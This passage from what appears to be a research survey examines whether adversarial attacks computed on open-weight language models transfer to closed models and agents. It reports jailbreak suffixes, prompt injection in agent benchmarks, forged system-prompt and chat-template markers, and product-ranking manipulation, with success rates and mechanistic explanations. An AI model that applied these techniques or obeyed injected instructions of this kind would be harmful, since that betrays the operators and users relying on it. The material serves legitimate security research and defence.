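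*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five ranks, where earlier published methods stopped at three or four, and makes the training penalty depend on how serious a violation is. Even a thorough test of which rank wins each conflict would not measure resistance to transferred strings, since a model could rank plain instructions perfectly and still fail against a string optimized on another model.

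Attackers can also exploit the ranking by imitating a system prompt. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that ordinary training data reinforces the ranking, because models in recorded conversations almost always follow the system prompt. A model that has learned to trust text labelled as a system prompt will give more weight to anything with that label, and attackers have used forged labels to make untrusted text look more authoritative. An attack that exploits this shared tendency might transfer between models more easily than one that exploits the quirks of a single model.

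### Human-written attacks that carry over

A large public competition in March and April 2025 showed that some attacks on deployment rules transfer. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper with contributors from the contest company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, reports the results for 22 models in 44 scenarios. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times.

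Several scenarios test whether an attack can make the model break an operator's rule. A medical clerk may look up only the current user's records, and the attacker wants someone else's. A sales agent must sell insulin at the regulated price, and the attacker tries to make it charge ten times as much. Other scenarios ask for malicious code or scams, which a model should refuse whatever its system prompt says, so the overall figures combine violations of operator rules with failures to refuse harmful requests.

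The organizers ran attacks that had worked on one model against each of the others, so the results measure transfer rather than how often several people discovered the same trick. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, and models from the same provider often shared weaknesses. One template, with only small changes for each task, got three Gemini models to break the rules in 45% to 58% of scenarios, and Llama 3.3 70B and Cohere's Command-R in 33%.

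The organizers also selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that were not in the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. A single attack per scenario succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the rate approached 100% for most models. These rates apply to an attacker who already has a collection of proven attacks. In the competition, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded.

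People wrote these attacks rather than optimizing them on an open-weight model. Participants could also see the target's replies and adapt, which an optimizer working on a surrogate cannot do. One of the most common strategies was to present text as a new or amended system prompt, and versions of it succeeded on every model and in every scenario. Rules in a system prompt can therefore fail in similar ways on many closed models, and a well-written message may be enough to exploit this. An optimizer might still find such messages on a surrogate, but in Li and colleagues' experiment, it did not improve on the human material for GPT-4o-mini in the main test.

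### Whether refusal results predict anything here

There are few direct measurements of this transfer, but the much larger literature on refusals may offer some evidence about the danger to operators. Models often enforce an operator's rule by refusing. For example, the training answers that Wallace and colleagues print include "Sorry, I can't help with that" for a user message that conflicts with the system prompt. A string that makes a model skip its usual refusal of harmful requests might make it skip this kind of refusal too.

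Some defences also target the string rather than the request. A filter that rejects improbable text, or a model that has learned to disregard gibberish, will stop a GCG string whether it is meant to elicit harmful content or to break an operator's rules. Unreadable strings transfer to newer closed models at low rates, and these defences are a reason to expect low rates against system prompts too. The 0.7% on GPT-4o-mini is consistent with that.

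Wallace and colleagues' model resisted jailbreaks better even though they trained it on none. This is weaker evidence of a link between the two kinds of rule than it seems, because they put the test jailbreaks in the system message, the highest rank, where a model that simply obeyed the ranking would have had no reason to ignore them. The improvement may reflect a greater readiness to refuse generally, which would also explain why the model turned down more harmless messages that resembled jailbreaks.

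The first argument against the inference is that models can perform differently at avoiding harmful output and at following rules. Mu and colleagues compared base models with their official chat versions, which had been safety-trained. The RuLES score fell from 6.11 to 4.33 out of 10 for Llama-2-7B and from 5.79 to 3.65 for Gemma-7B. They concluded that training a model to avoid harmful output isn't enough to make it follow rules.

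The full results are more mixed. Most of Gemma's loss came from duties, where its score in ordinary conversation fell from 6.96 to 0.68. On prohibitions, the chat version scored higher than the base model when the user asked directly for a violation (7.38 against 5.60). Safety training may therefore help a model keep a secret while making it worse at saying what its operator requires. If so, a model's refusal rate would predict its compliance with some of the operator's rules better than with others.

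A model may also follow an operator's rule through a different mechanism from the one it uses to refuse harmful requests. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that strings were more likely to transfer when they pushed a model's internal state further away from a direction associated with refusing. If a shop's assistant avoids promising refunds without anything resembling a refusal, for instance by offering to pass the customer to the staff, that push may not help the attacker. The paper studied harmful requests, so it is only an inference that a string could be very effective against refusals and still be useless against the refund rule.

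The baseline refusal rate also varies between models. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that whole conversations optimized on an open-weight OpenAI model and replayed unchanged got harmful answers from GPT-5 in 70% of cases and from two Claude models in 15% to 17.5%.

Failures against refusal training probably generalize to system prompts better than successes do. If a closed product blocks strings because they are unreadable, it should block them whatever the attacker's goal. Success against refusal training is weak evidence that a string can defeat a particular line in a system prompt, because the success may depend on a mechanism that plays no part in following that line. As the competition shows, a low success rate for GCG strings against refusal training doesn't mean that readable attacks on an operator's rules will also fail.

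### The missing measurement

A brief search found no published test that optimized strings on open-weight models to break an operator's rules and then sent them unchanged to current closed models. The available results meet only some of these conditions. PLeak's targets on Poe ran on unknown models and may have had no rule against revealing their prompts. The RuLES strings were tested only on the models they were optimized on. The GPT-4o-mini result covers one small, older model. Strings that Hofer and colleagues computed on Qwen3-4B succeeded in under 2% of attempts on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but those strings were placed in material that an agent read, not in a user's message.

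The experiment would not be especially difficult. A researcher who pays for access to a closed model can write the system prompt, and so knows the rule and its exact wording without knowing the weights. The researcher would optimize the attack strings against stand-in prompts only and keep the real prompt for the test. For comparison, the researcher would also test each rule with plain requests and handwritten attacks, using the same number of tries.

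Another control is to send the same string with the rule deleted from the system prompt, which matters more here than it does for refusals. If the assistant still doesn't promise a refund, the string doesn't produce its intended behavior on the new model, and its failure can't be used to judge how well the model obeys its operator. If the assistant promises a refund only when the rule is absent, the model followed the rule despite the attack.

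## Transfer of injected instructions to closed agents

Judges can mistake a useless reply for a harmful one, but an agent's actions leave a record. If an online shop lets its assistant issue refunds and an attacker hides an instruction to issue one in a product review, a program can check the shop's accounts to see whether the money was sent, without reading the assistant's reply.

Hofer and colleagues ran their tests in AgentDojo, a public test environment in which an agent handles simulated email, bank payments, travel bookings and workplace chat. Each test case pairs a user's task with an attacker's task and places the injected text where untrusted text would normally appear, such as the body of an email. A short program then checks the simulated mailbox or bank account, so a payment that the agent announces but never makes counts as a failure.

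AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker's task as an ordinary user request, to check that the agent can do it. Otherwise, an agent could seem safe only because it is incompetent. For example, the small open-weight model Gemma3-4B resisted injections better than Qwen3-4B, but it was also worse at the users' own tasks.

The program makes the measurement cleaner, but the attack also has to achieve more. The agent must call the right tool with the right details, so a reply that only opens with "Sure, here is" does not count as a success. Even on Qwen3-4B, the best attack succeeded in only 45.2% of attempts, whereas papers on refusals often report rates above 80% on open-weight models.

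### Strings computed on a small Qwen model

Hofer and colleagues used GCG on Qwen3-4B for the white-box attack. Each injection contained a plain statement of the attacker's goal, such as deleting a certain file, with optimized tokens around it. The target output was a sentence announcing the agent's action. This worked better than targeting the exact tool call, which is long and fails if a single character is wrong. They optimized some strings for a single test case, and universal strings over 18 cases so that the same tokens could surround any goal.

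Across all 80 test cases, the single-task strings succeeded in 23.0% of attempts on Qwen3-4B and the universal ones in 24.1%. For the transfer test, the researchers chose 20 cases with strings that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B, and sent those strings unchanged to seven other models:

| Model | Single-task strings | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
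| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% each | under 2% each |

Each rate represents about 480 attempts (20 cases, four optimization runs and six tries per string), so "under 2%" means fewer than ten successes. These 20 preselected cases are also the favourable ones. Over the full set of 80, the transferred strings succeeded on GPT-5 less than 1% of the time.

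Model size doesn't explain the gap. Qwen3-235B has almost sixty times as many parameters as the surrogate and still carried out the attacker's task in at least a quarter of attempts, while GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, almost never did. Hofer and colleagues conclude that the strings are largely specific to a model family.

The success rates within the Qwen family may overstate the effect of the optimized tokens, because every injection also contains an instruction that any model can read. On Qwen3-4B, the plain instruction alone succeeded in about 25% of attempts in the workplace chat cases and 20% in the banking cases, but almost never in the other two domains. It could also account for some of the successes on the larger Qwen models. On GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the instruction and the tokens together almost never succeeded, so there were few successes to attribute to either.

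Universal strings had a lower success rate than single-task strings on the surrogate, but they kept more of it when transferred to other models. On Qwen3-32B, they kept about three quarters of their success rate, while single-task strings kept two fifths. Optimizing a string for many tasks may also make it less dependent on the details of one model. The effect is modest, and it didn't help on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

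The 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash is the only sign of transfer to a closed model here. It comes from four universal strings, so one that happened to work well could account for most of it.

All of these strings came from a single, very small surrogate model. Hofer and colleagues note that optimizing on several models together might raise transfer to other model families. They also leave open whether the gap will last as open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

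### Searching on GPT-5 itself

When Hofer and colleagues ran TAP directly on GPT-5, it succeeded in under 5% of attempts. That was still several times the success rate of the transferred GCG strings on the same 80 cases, so access to GPT-5's responses was more useful than access to the weights of a small Qwen model.

The TAP figures depend on which model writes the attacks. The main experiment used GPT-5. Replacing it with GPT-5-mini lowered the universal version's success rate on GPT-5 from 4.7% to 0.4%.

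The successful texts also differed between the two targets. Claiming authority and ordering the agent to drop its current task was often enough on Qwen3-4B. GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders and continued the user's task. The texts that did work on GPT-5 presented the harmful action as a normal part of the document or as a step the user's task required.

This suggests why an easily broken surrogate may be a poor place to search. A generic command often broke Qwen3-4B on the first attempt, and TAP stops at the first text that works, so a search on Qwen3-4B would rarely reach the subtler texts needed to break GPT-5. This is an inference, because the transfer test covered only GCG strings.

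GPT-5 also often asked for more details instead of acting, even when the injected text told it not to ask questions. This happens to defeat injections, because the attacker isn't in the conversation and can't answer.

In a side experiment, Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-based shortlist with random token proposals and kept everything else the same. On two of the four domains, the random version succeeded in about 33% of attempts on Qwen3-4B, compared with about 25% for the standard version. This agrees with the near tie between RAILS and GCG on Llama 2. The lack of gradients may therefore not be the outsider's main handicap. But the random version, like RAILS, still needs the loss, which an outsider can't compute on a closed target.

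### Human-written attacks, rerun on fifteen models

The Gray Swan competition produced much more evidence about transfer between agents, although people wrote its attacks and no optimizer was involved. Afterwards, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 of the successful injections and ran each one once on all 13 models from the competition, plus Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 with reasoning turned off. (Four models that can't process images skipped the attacks on computer-use agents.)

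An attack usually had to pass two checks to count as successful. In one scenario, the attacker wants an email agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read so that the user misses it. A program checks whether the agent marked the message as read, and then a language model judges whether the agent's summary omits this action. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks, seven used only the program and two used only the language model.

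The second check lowers the success rates considerably. Only about 24% of the harmful actions that Claude Opus 4.5 took in the competition also passed the judge, so the 0.5% attack success rate against it implies that it took a harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. An attack that gets an agent to take a harmful action and then disclose it counts as a failure here but as a success in AgentDojo.

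The results of the rerun depended heavily on which model an attack had originally broken:

| Attacks that had broken | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (same model again) | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models |

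Attacks that had worked on a robust model usually worked on weaker ones too, about as reliably as they worked on the robust model a second time. Attacks that had worked on a weaker model rarely worked on more robust ones. The success rate of Qwen3 VL attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 rounds to 0%, meaning at most one of the 276 worked.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses, which many models share. That may be true, but simple arithmetic would produce much of the asymmetry anyway. Suppose researchers try the same 1,000 texts on an easy model and a hard one. 80 work on the easy model, five on the hard one, and four on both:

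rate (hard → easy) = works on both ÷ works on the hard model = 4 ÷ 5 = 80%

rate (easy → hard) = works on both ÷ works on the easy model = 4 ÷ 80 = 5%

The same four texts produce both rates. Whenever one model is much easier to break than another, the measured transfer rate from the hard model to the easy one must be higher than the rate in the other direction, regardless of why the attacks work. The competition didn't use the same texts on every model, so the calculation applies only loosely, but the gap in difficulty was about this large. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5% of attempts, 17 times the rate for Claude Opus 4.5.

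The choice of scenarios could add to the effect. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only about a third of the scenarios, so the 44 successful attacks against it all come from those. If any agent is easy to fool in those scenarios, the attacks would often succeed against other models even if their wording were no better than that of other attacks. Comparing attacks from different sources within the same scenario would show whether this is the case.

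These results also have two smaller limitations. With 44 attacks and one try each, a rate of 44% is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. Each target's total also includes reruns of attacks that had originally broken that same model. About 67 attacks, or 2.5% of the whole collection, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and at least 22 of those had originally broken it. Without them, the success rate is at most 1.7%.

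These results do not change what an attacker with only an open-weight model can do. The high success rates came from attacks that people developed with access to Claude Opus 4.5 itself. The success of attacks developed on Qwen depends on how robust the closed target is.

Closed models are not necessarily robust. Gemini 2.5 Pro is closed, but it was the most vulnerable model in the competition, and 45% of the whole collection of attacks worked on it. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figure was 16%. Transfer from open to closed models is weak because the best-defended models in these tests were closed. Keeping the weights private doesn't by itself block an injected instruction that works on many models.

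Hofer and colleagues support their transfer gap by citing 95 attacks from the competition that broke Qwen3 VL but failed on every closed model. The organizers published these attacks with their test software. The set includes only attacks that failed to transfer, so its size doesn't show how often attacks from Qwen fail. The 0% and 1% rates on the two Claude models are much better evidence.

The organizers asked providers to switch off the filters normally used with some of these models, and most models ran without reasoning, so the rates describe the models rather than finished products. The targets date from 2025. Because such results go out of date quickly, the organizers intended to repeat the competition every quarter with new models and scenarios.

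### Studies that report more transfer

*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates for strings that were actually computed on an open-weight model. The attack is meant to slow an agent down. An optimized string, placed in something the agent reads, gets it to open a web page that the attacker controls. The page contains a long reasoning problem, which the agent works through before returning to the user's task. The agent still completes the task correctly, but much later and at a higher cost.

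The researchers optimized the string and the page on a shopping agent running Llama-3.1-70B, then sent both unchanged to two closed models:

| Model running the shopping agent | Success rate | Reasoning tokens, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B (surrogate) | 87% | 9.7 times |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 26% | 5.1 times |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21% | 4.8 times |

The success rate is the product of two measured rates, one for opening the page and one for taking up the problem on it. With 50 tasks per setting, the difference between 26% and 21% could easily be chance. The gap between these rates and the "under 2%" on GPT-5 is too large to be chance, but differences between the target models explain some of it. Nearly every transferred attack on refusals also worked on GPT-3.5, and Gemini 1.5 Flash dates from 2024.

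The attacker's goal is also easier to reach because opening a web page is a routine step for a shopping agent and looks harmless. Even an agent that has learned to be careful about sending money or deleting files has no particular reason to refuse.

OTora's other transfer tests show that a closed target isn't necessarily the main obstacle. Success on the same shopping task fell to 31% when the target was switched to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, which is not much above the rates on the closed models. It fell to 29% when the model was still Llama-3.1-70B but the attack moved to an email agent, so changing the tools and task reduced success about as much as changing the model. A real attacker would often face both changes at once, and none of these figures covers that case. Searching directly on GPT-3.5 Turbo did better than transfer, succeeding roughly 30% to 48% of the time depending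 on the agent.

Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, studied a different sort of transfer. Their attack puts forged chat-template markers into the text that a tool returns, so that the injected instruction appears to come from the system prompt or the user. On six open-weight models, forging each model's own markers raised average success in AgentDojo from 5.18% to 32.05%. The markers of closed models are secret, so the researchers borrowed formats from open-weight ones. In AgentDojo, the results on three closed models were as follows:

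| Injected text | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 6.4% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Least successful borrowed format | 2.6% | 10.8% | 1.3% |
| Average of seven borrowed formats | 17.7% | 24.6% | 5.0% |
| Most successful borrowed format | 40.1% | 37.0% | 10.3% |

An attacker who hasn't tried all seven formats on the target should expect about their average success rate. On average, the borrowed markers roughly tripled success on GPT-4o and Grok-3 and did slightly worse than plain text on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

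On InjecAgent, an older and simpler set of agent tests, all seven formats beat plain text on Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaging 14.4% against 1.4%. On AgentDojo, five of the seven did worse than plain text on the same model. Whether an attack seems to transfer can therefore depend on the choice of test cases.

Chang and colleagues' results show that an attack can work on a model whose internals the attacker has never seen by exploiting a convention that many models share. The competition's results also suggest this, since attacks that forged markers or earlier turns of the conversation were among the most successful of those rerun there, succeeding around 30% of the time. No algorithm searched for Chang and colleagues' texts, however, so their results don't show that optimized strings transfer.

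In the plain-text row, an ordinary written injection succeeded in 8.2% of AgentDojo tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Hofer and colleagues' universal GCG strings succeeded in 7.7% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models and task selections differ, but the comparison gives little reason to think that the optimized tokens achieved anything on Gemini that a plain message wouldn't have.

### Moving a product up the list

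Some attacks don't require the model to do anything forbidden. A shop might ask a language model to rank ten kettles by how well they suit a customer, and a seller might add a sentence to one product's description to move it up the list. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) automates this with a variant of GCG that builds the added passage one token at a time. Its loss combines how unlikely the model is to name the seller's product first with how unnatural the next token looks as ordinary language. The weight on naturalness varies by token and is greater where the model is confident about what should come next.

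Xing and colleagues measure success by the product's average position among ten products in random order, which they assume to be 5.5 without an attack. On four small open-weight models and three product categories, their passages lowered the average to between 2.36 and 5.33. An earlier method based on GCG, which produced much less natural text, resulted in averages between 5.59 and 6.91, so in every test it did no better than the assumed average for an unaltered description. However, a particular product may naturally rank higher or lower than 5.5.

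All of these positions come from the models on which the researchers optimized the passages. Xing and colleagues also report that the passages transfer to other models, but this is a much weaker claim than transfer in AgentDojo because partial effects count. Moving a kettle from an average of fifth place to fourth counts as an effect, while an injection that brings an agent halfway to sending an email has achieved nothing. If both attacks become much less effective on a new model, the ranking attack can still show a measurable gain while the email attack scores zero.

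The attack also does not require the model to break a rule. The model's task is to choose among products based on their descriptions, and a persuasive sentence in a description is hard to distinguish from advertising. Training a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text would help only if the description contained an instruction.

### Readable and unreadable text on the same targets

Readability may not explain the remaining differences, even though Hofer and colleagues' strings were mostly noise and nearly all the attacks that transferred well were readable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two targets that allow a rough check, appears in both Hofer and colleagues' transfer test and the competition. Optimized noise from Qwen3-4B succeeded on it in under 2% of attempts, and readable attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL succeeded in 1%, so readable text from a weak source did no better than noise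 on this robust target.

Readable attacks succeeded more often than noise on the Gemini 2.5 models. The noise reached a success rate of at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while 45% of the competition's readable attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. That 45% includes attacks people had written for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the two models aren't identical, so the advantage of readable text is smaller than the gap between these figures. Readability seems to help when the target already follows injected instructions fairly often. Against a model that rarely follows them, the attacks that worked were ones people had already tested on a model about as hard to fool.

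## Why some strings transfer and others do not

In 2023, one GCG string got harmful answers from GPT-3.5 for nearly half the requests and from Claude 2 for almost none, though the optimizer had used neither model. A good explanation of transfer would predict that difference. Researchers have looked for one in the models' internals, their training and the optimization itself. Much of their evidence comes from one model at a time, so it explains why a string that works on one request also works on others. They often only guess whether the same causes make a string work on a second model.

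### The refusal direction

Each layer of a model produces its own activations for every token, and researchers can treat these as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, build on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that one direction in this space largely controls whether a model refuses:

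refusal direction = average activation for harmful requests − average activation for harmless requests

Subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones gives a difference associated with refusal. Both averages are taken at the last token of the request, at one chosen layer. Adding this difference to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones. If refusal works this way in many models, a string might transfer because it moves all of them away from refusing.

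Ball and colleagues measured three things for each pair of request and string:

- how far the request alone points along the refusal direction, which they call refusal connectivity;
- how much the string reduces that amount, which they call suffix push;
- how far the string moves the activation in every other direction, which they call orthogonal shift.

If a request scores 8 along the refusal direction on its own and 3 with the string attached, the push is 5. Strings with a larger push should succeed more often, and requests with high connectivity should be harder to break.

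The researchers computed 10,000 GCG strings on each of four small open-weight models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They tried every string on the 99 requests it had not been optimized for, which gave 990,000 results per model. Push predicted success on all four models. When push was one standard deviation larger, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were about 37 times higher on Llama 2, 21 times higher on Qwen2.5-3B and 3 times higher on Llama-3.2-1B. High connectivity lowered the odds on three of the models, and on Vicuna it mattered more than push.

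Orthogonal shift is harder to interpret. On its own, it was associated with more success on every model, but when the regression also included the other two properties, the association became negative on Vicuna and Llama 2. Similarity of meaning between the old request and the new one explained at most 5% of the variation. Some strings failed on the request they were optimized for but worked on others.

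These are correlations, and they may overstate the causal role of push because it is so close to the outcome. A string that gets a model to answer presumably has to suppress refusal somewhere in the activations, so a large push could be a sign of success rather than its cause. Ball and colleagues therefore also tried changing the properties directly. When they had Vicuna reword the requests, rewordings that pointed less towards refusal were easier to break, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, or about 1% and 3% of the variation. They also rewarded GCG for producing a larger push on Llama 3.2. Success rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, and the strongest settings gave lower rates than ordinary GCG. Push probably has some causal effect, but a much weaker one than the regressions suggest.

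The test between models covered only one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen. For strings computed on Llama and tried on Qwen, an increase of one standard deviation in push was associated with about 3.8 times higher odds of success, and high connectivity was again associated with failure. From Qwen to Llama, so few strings worked that the regression found no significant effects. Ball and colleagues describe this asymmetry as strings transferring more easily from a better-aligned model to a less aligned one. But Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to break with its own strings, and an easy target will show more successes whatever the source, as in the competition's reruns between agents.

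The explanation is also incomplete. Each model has its own refusal direction, computed from its own activations, so push can explain transfer only if a string that pushes one model away from refusing also pushes the other away. Ball and colleagues don't report how closely the two pushes correspond. If they rarely correspond, the refusal direction can explain how a string works after it has transferred, but it can't help predict which strings will transfer.

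### Capturing the last tokens before the reply

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found that GCG strings work mainly through the few template tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. Only the attention mechanism moves information from one token to another, so the researchers could block particular routes and see which attacks failed. They tested 1,000 successful attacks on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Nearly all failed when the researchers blocked the route from the string to the template tokens, but blocking the route from the string to the reply's opening words stopped them only occasionally. Blocking the route to the template tokens still stopped most of the attacks when the researchers wrote the affirmative opening themselves, so the string does more than make the model say "Sure".

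They also ran the test in reverse. In failed attacks, they replaced the attention output at the template tokens with the output from a successful attack on the same request. Most of these attacks then succeeded, even though their text had not changed.

Ben-Tov and colleagues then measured how much of the information reaching the last template token comes from the string:

dominance of the string = the string's contribution to the attention output ÷ the total attention output

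The contributions of all the tokens add up to 1, so a larger contribution from the string leaves less for the rest of the prompt. GCG strings contributed over 1.5 times as much as other added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, and in some layers they made up nearly the whole total. The harmful request's contribution fell to almost nothing. This could cause the push away from refusal, since a model is less likely to refuse if little information about the request reaches the point where the reply begins.

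Dominance also predicted universality, the share of requests a string works on. Ben-Tov and colleagues optimized each string for one request and tested it on 741. Most strings worked on more than 2% of them, and the best worked on 20% to 60%. The correlation between dominance and universality was 0.55 on Gemma 2 and 0.62 on Qwen 2.5. It held even when the researchers measured dominance only in attempts that ended in a refusal, so dominance is more than a by-product of success.

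Intervening on attention capture had larger effects than intervening on the refusal direction. Rewarding the optimizer for capturing attention raised the average share of requests on which a string succeeded from 11% to 21% on Gemma 2 and from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1, but only from 35% to 39% on Qwen 2.5. Weakening the capture worked as a defence. The researchers assembled a set of attacks with a 60% success rate on each model, then scaled down the strongest 1% of contributions from the user's text to the template tokens. The success rate fell to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, while scores on ordinary tasks fell by at most about two percentage points.

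Ben-Tov and colleagues did not test whether a string optimized on one model works on another. Template tokens differ between models, even between models that share a base, so a string that dominates the tokens before a Gemma reply may have no special influence on the tokens before a Claude reply.

On this account, a string that draws attention away from the harmful request might also draw it away from the system prompt, including the shop's rule about refunds. Even then, the string would have to make the assistant promise a refund, and capturing attention alone doesn't explain how it would do that on a model it wasn't optimized on.

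### Common ancestry

Zou and colleagues noticed that their strings worked much better on GPT models than on Claude. They suggested this might be because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. A model trained on another model's outputs might also pick up some of that other model's weaknesses.

If Vicuna's link to ChatGPT explains the transfer, strings from Vicuna should do especially well on GPT-3.5, and strings from unrelated surrogates should do worse there. The 2023 results fit this only partly. Strings computed on Vicuna alone did far better on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 1, but they did nearly as well on Google's PaLM-2 when given more tries per request. The link also can't explain why adding Guanaco as a surrogate raised success on Claude 1 much more than on either GPT model, though luck in the search might, given how few strings there were. GPT-3.5 is also an easy target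 for almost any attack, so success on it is weak evidence that transfer depends on the target being related to the surrogate.

A better comparison comes from Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, who computed strings on three unrelated surrogates with the same method, a relative of GCG designed to transfer, and tried them on the same targets:

| Strings computed on | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2 | Yi-1.5-9B |
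|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 2% | 3% | 1% | 2% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14% | 11% | 20% | 16% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5% | 4% | 22% | 3% | 25% |

Vicuna was the worst surrogate for GPT-3.5, even though it is supposed to have inherited that model's answers. Strings optimized on Qwen2.5 transferred no better to an earlier Qwen model than to GPT-3.5, and strings optimized on Llama 3 transferred to that Qwen model much better. The transfer rates to GPT-3.5 are far below those in other papers, so the comparison between surrogates is more useful than the rates themselves. That comparison is still hard to reconcile with the idea that ancestry is the main cause of transfer.

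The same experiment also tested transfer between even more closely related models, an original and a copy with slightly adjusted weights. The adjustment is a defence called TrapSuffix. Du and colleagues choose a set of rare tokens and train the model so that an optimizer searching for an attack string is drawn towards them. The search then either stalls or produces a string containing those tokens, which the provider can recognize. Strings that worked on the original Vicuna, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models had a 0% success rate on the adjusted version of each.

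A model and its lightly adjusted copy share almost everything, so this result shows that shared ancestry isn't enough for transfer. Ordinary fine-tuning might not have the same effect, because this training was designed to defeat optimized strings. The success rate also excludes attacks that worked but contained enough of the planted tokens to be traceable. The paper's summary puts the average success rate under the defence below 0.01%, but its results give 0.01 as a fraction, which is 1%. A fairer test would be to adjust a model for an unrelated purpose and count how many of the old strings still work.

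Evidence from families of models points both ways. Hofer and colleagues' strings from a small Qwen model kept much of their effect on larger ones, while Meade and colleagues found no transfer between the two sizes of Llama 2. Wu and colleagues provide the fullest grid, although their ECHO method rewords the request instead of adding a string. They kept up to 25 prompts per request from the search on each model and counted a success if any of them worked on the new one:

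| Prompts optimized on | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 2 (13B) | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | – | 53.3% | 52.7% | 54.6% | 55.4% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 52.9% | – | 53.7% | 50.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 30.8% | 34.8% | – | 61.2% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 28.5% | 27.1% | 60.6% | – | 63.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 33.3% | 31.2% | 60.8% | 65.0% | – |

In the first two columns, prompts seem to transfer better within a model family. Prompts from one Llama 2 model worked on another about 53% of the time, while prompts from models outside the family worked 27% to 35% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that the same surface patterns trigger refusals in models with the same safety training.

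Llama 3.1 comes from the same company as Llama 2, but it was slightly harder to break with Llama 2 prompts than with prompts from Qwen or Gemma. Prompts transferred better among the three newer models, which come from three different companies, than from Llama 2 to any of them. If the grid reflects similarity between models at all, it is similarity in how and when they were trained, and a model's name is a poor guide to that.

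These prompts also transferred between the two Llama 2 models, where Meade and colleagues' GCG strings had failed. Reworded requests may depend less on the quirks of one model than gibberish strings do. However, Wu and colleagues allowed 25 prompts per request and did not report how often the plain requests succeeded with the same number of tries. When they sent prompts to GPT-5.4 without further search, 10% of requests succeeded, far below every rate in the grid. The closed product mostly either lacked the weaknesses that the open models share or covered them with filters.

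### Overfitting to the surrogate

A string can also fail to transfer because it has been optimized too closely to the surrogate. This resembles overfitting, in which a machine learning model learns accidental details of its training examples instead of the general pattern. Early swaps may exploit something common to many models, such as a tendency to continue an affirmative opening. Once those gains run out, the optimizer can lower the loss further only by exploiting quirks of the surrogate's weights, and a later swap may even undo a change that helped the string work on other models.

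If strings overfit to the surrogate, transfer should first rise and then fall during a single run while the surrogate's loss keeps improving. Zou and colleagues saw this pattern in the run they tracked. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one run, and each token swap can change success on a closed model for reasons unrelated to overfitting. The same rise and fall across many runs would be far more convincing.

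Ben-Tov and colleagues found that a string's influence on the template tokens generally grew during optimization, and that strings with more influence tended to succeed on more requests. Longer optimization could therefore make a string work on more requests while making it more specific to the model it was optimized on.

Overfitting would also help explain the 0% transfer between the original models and their TrapSuffix versions, since a string tuned closely to one set of weights may stop working after a small change to them. But the defence should produce the same result even without overfitting, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

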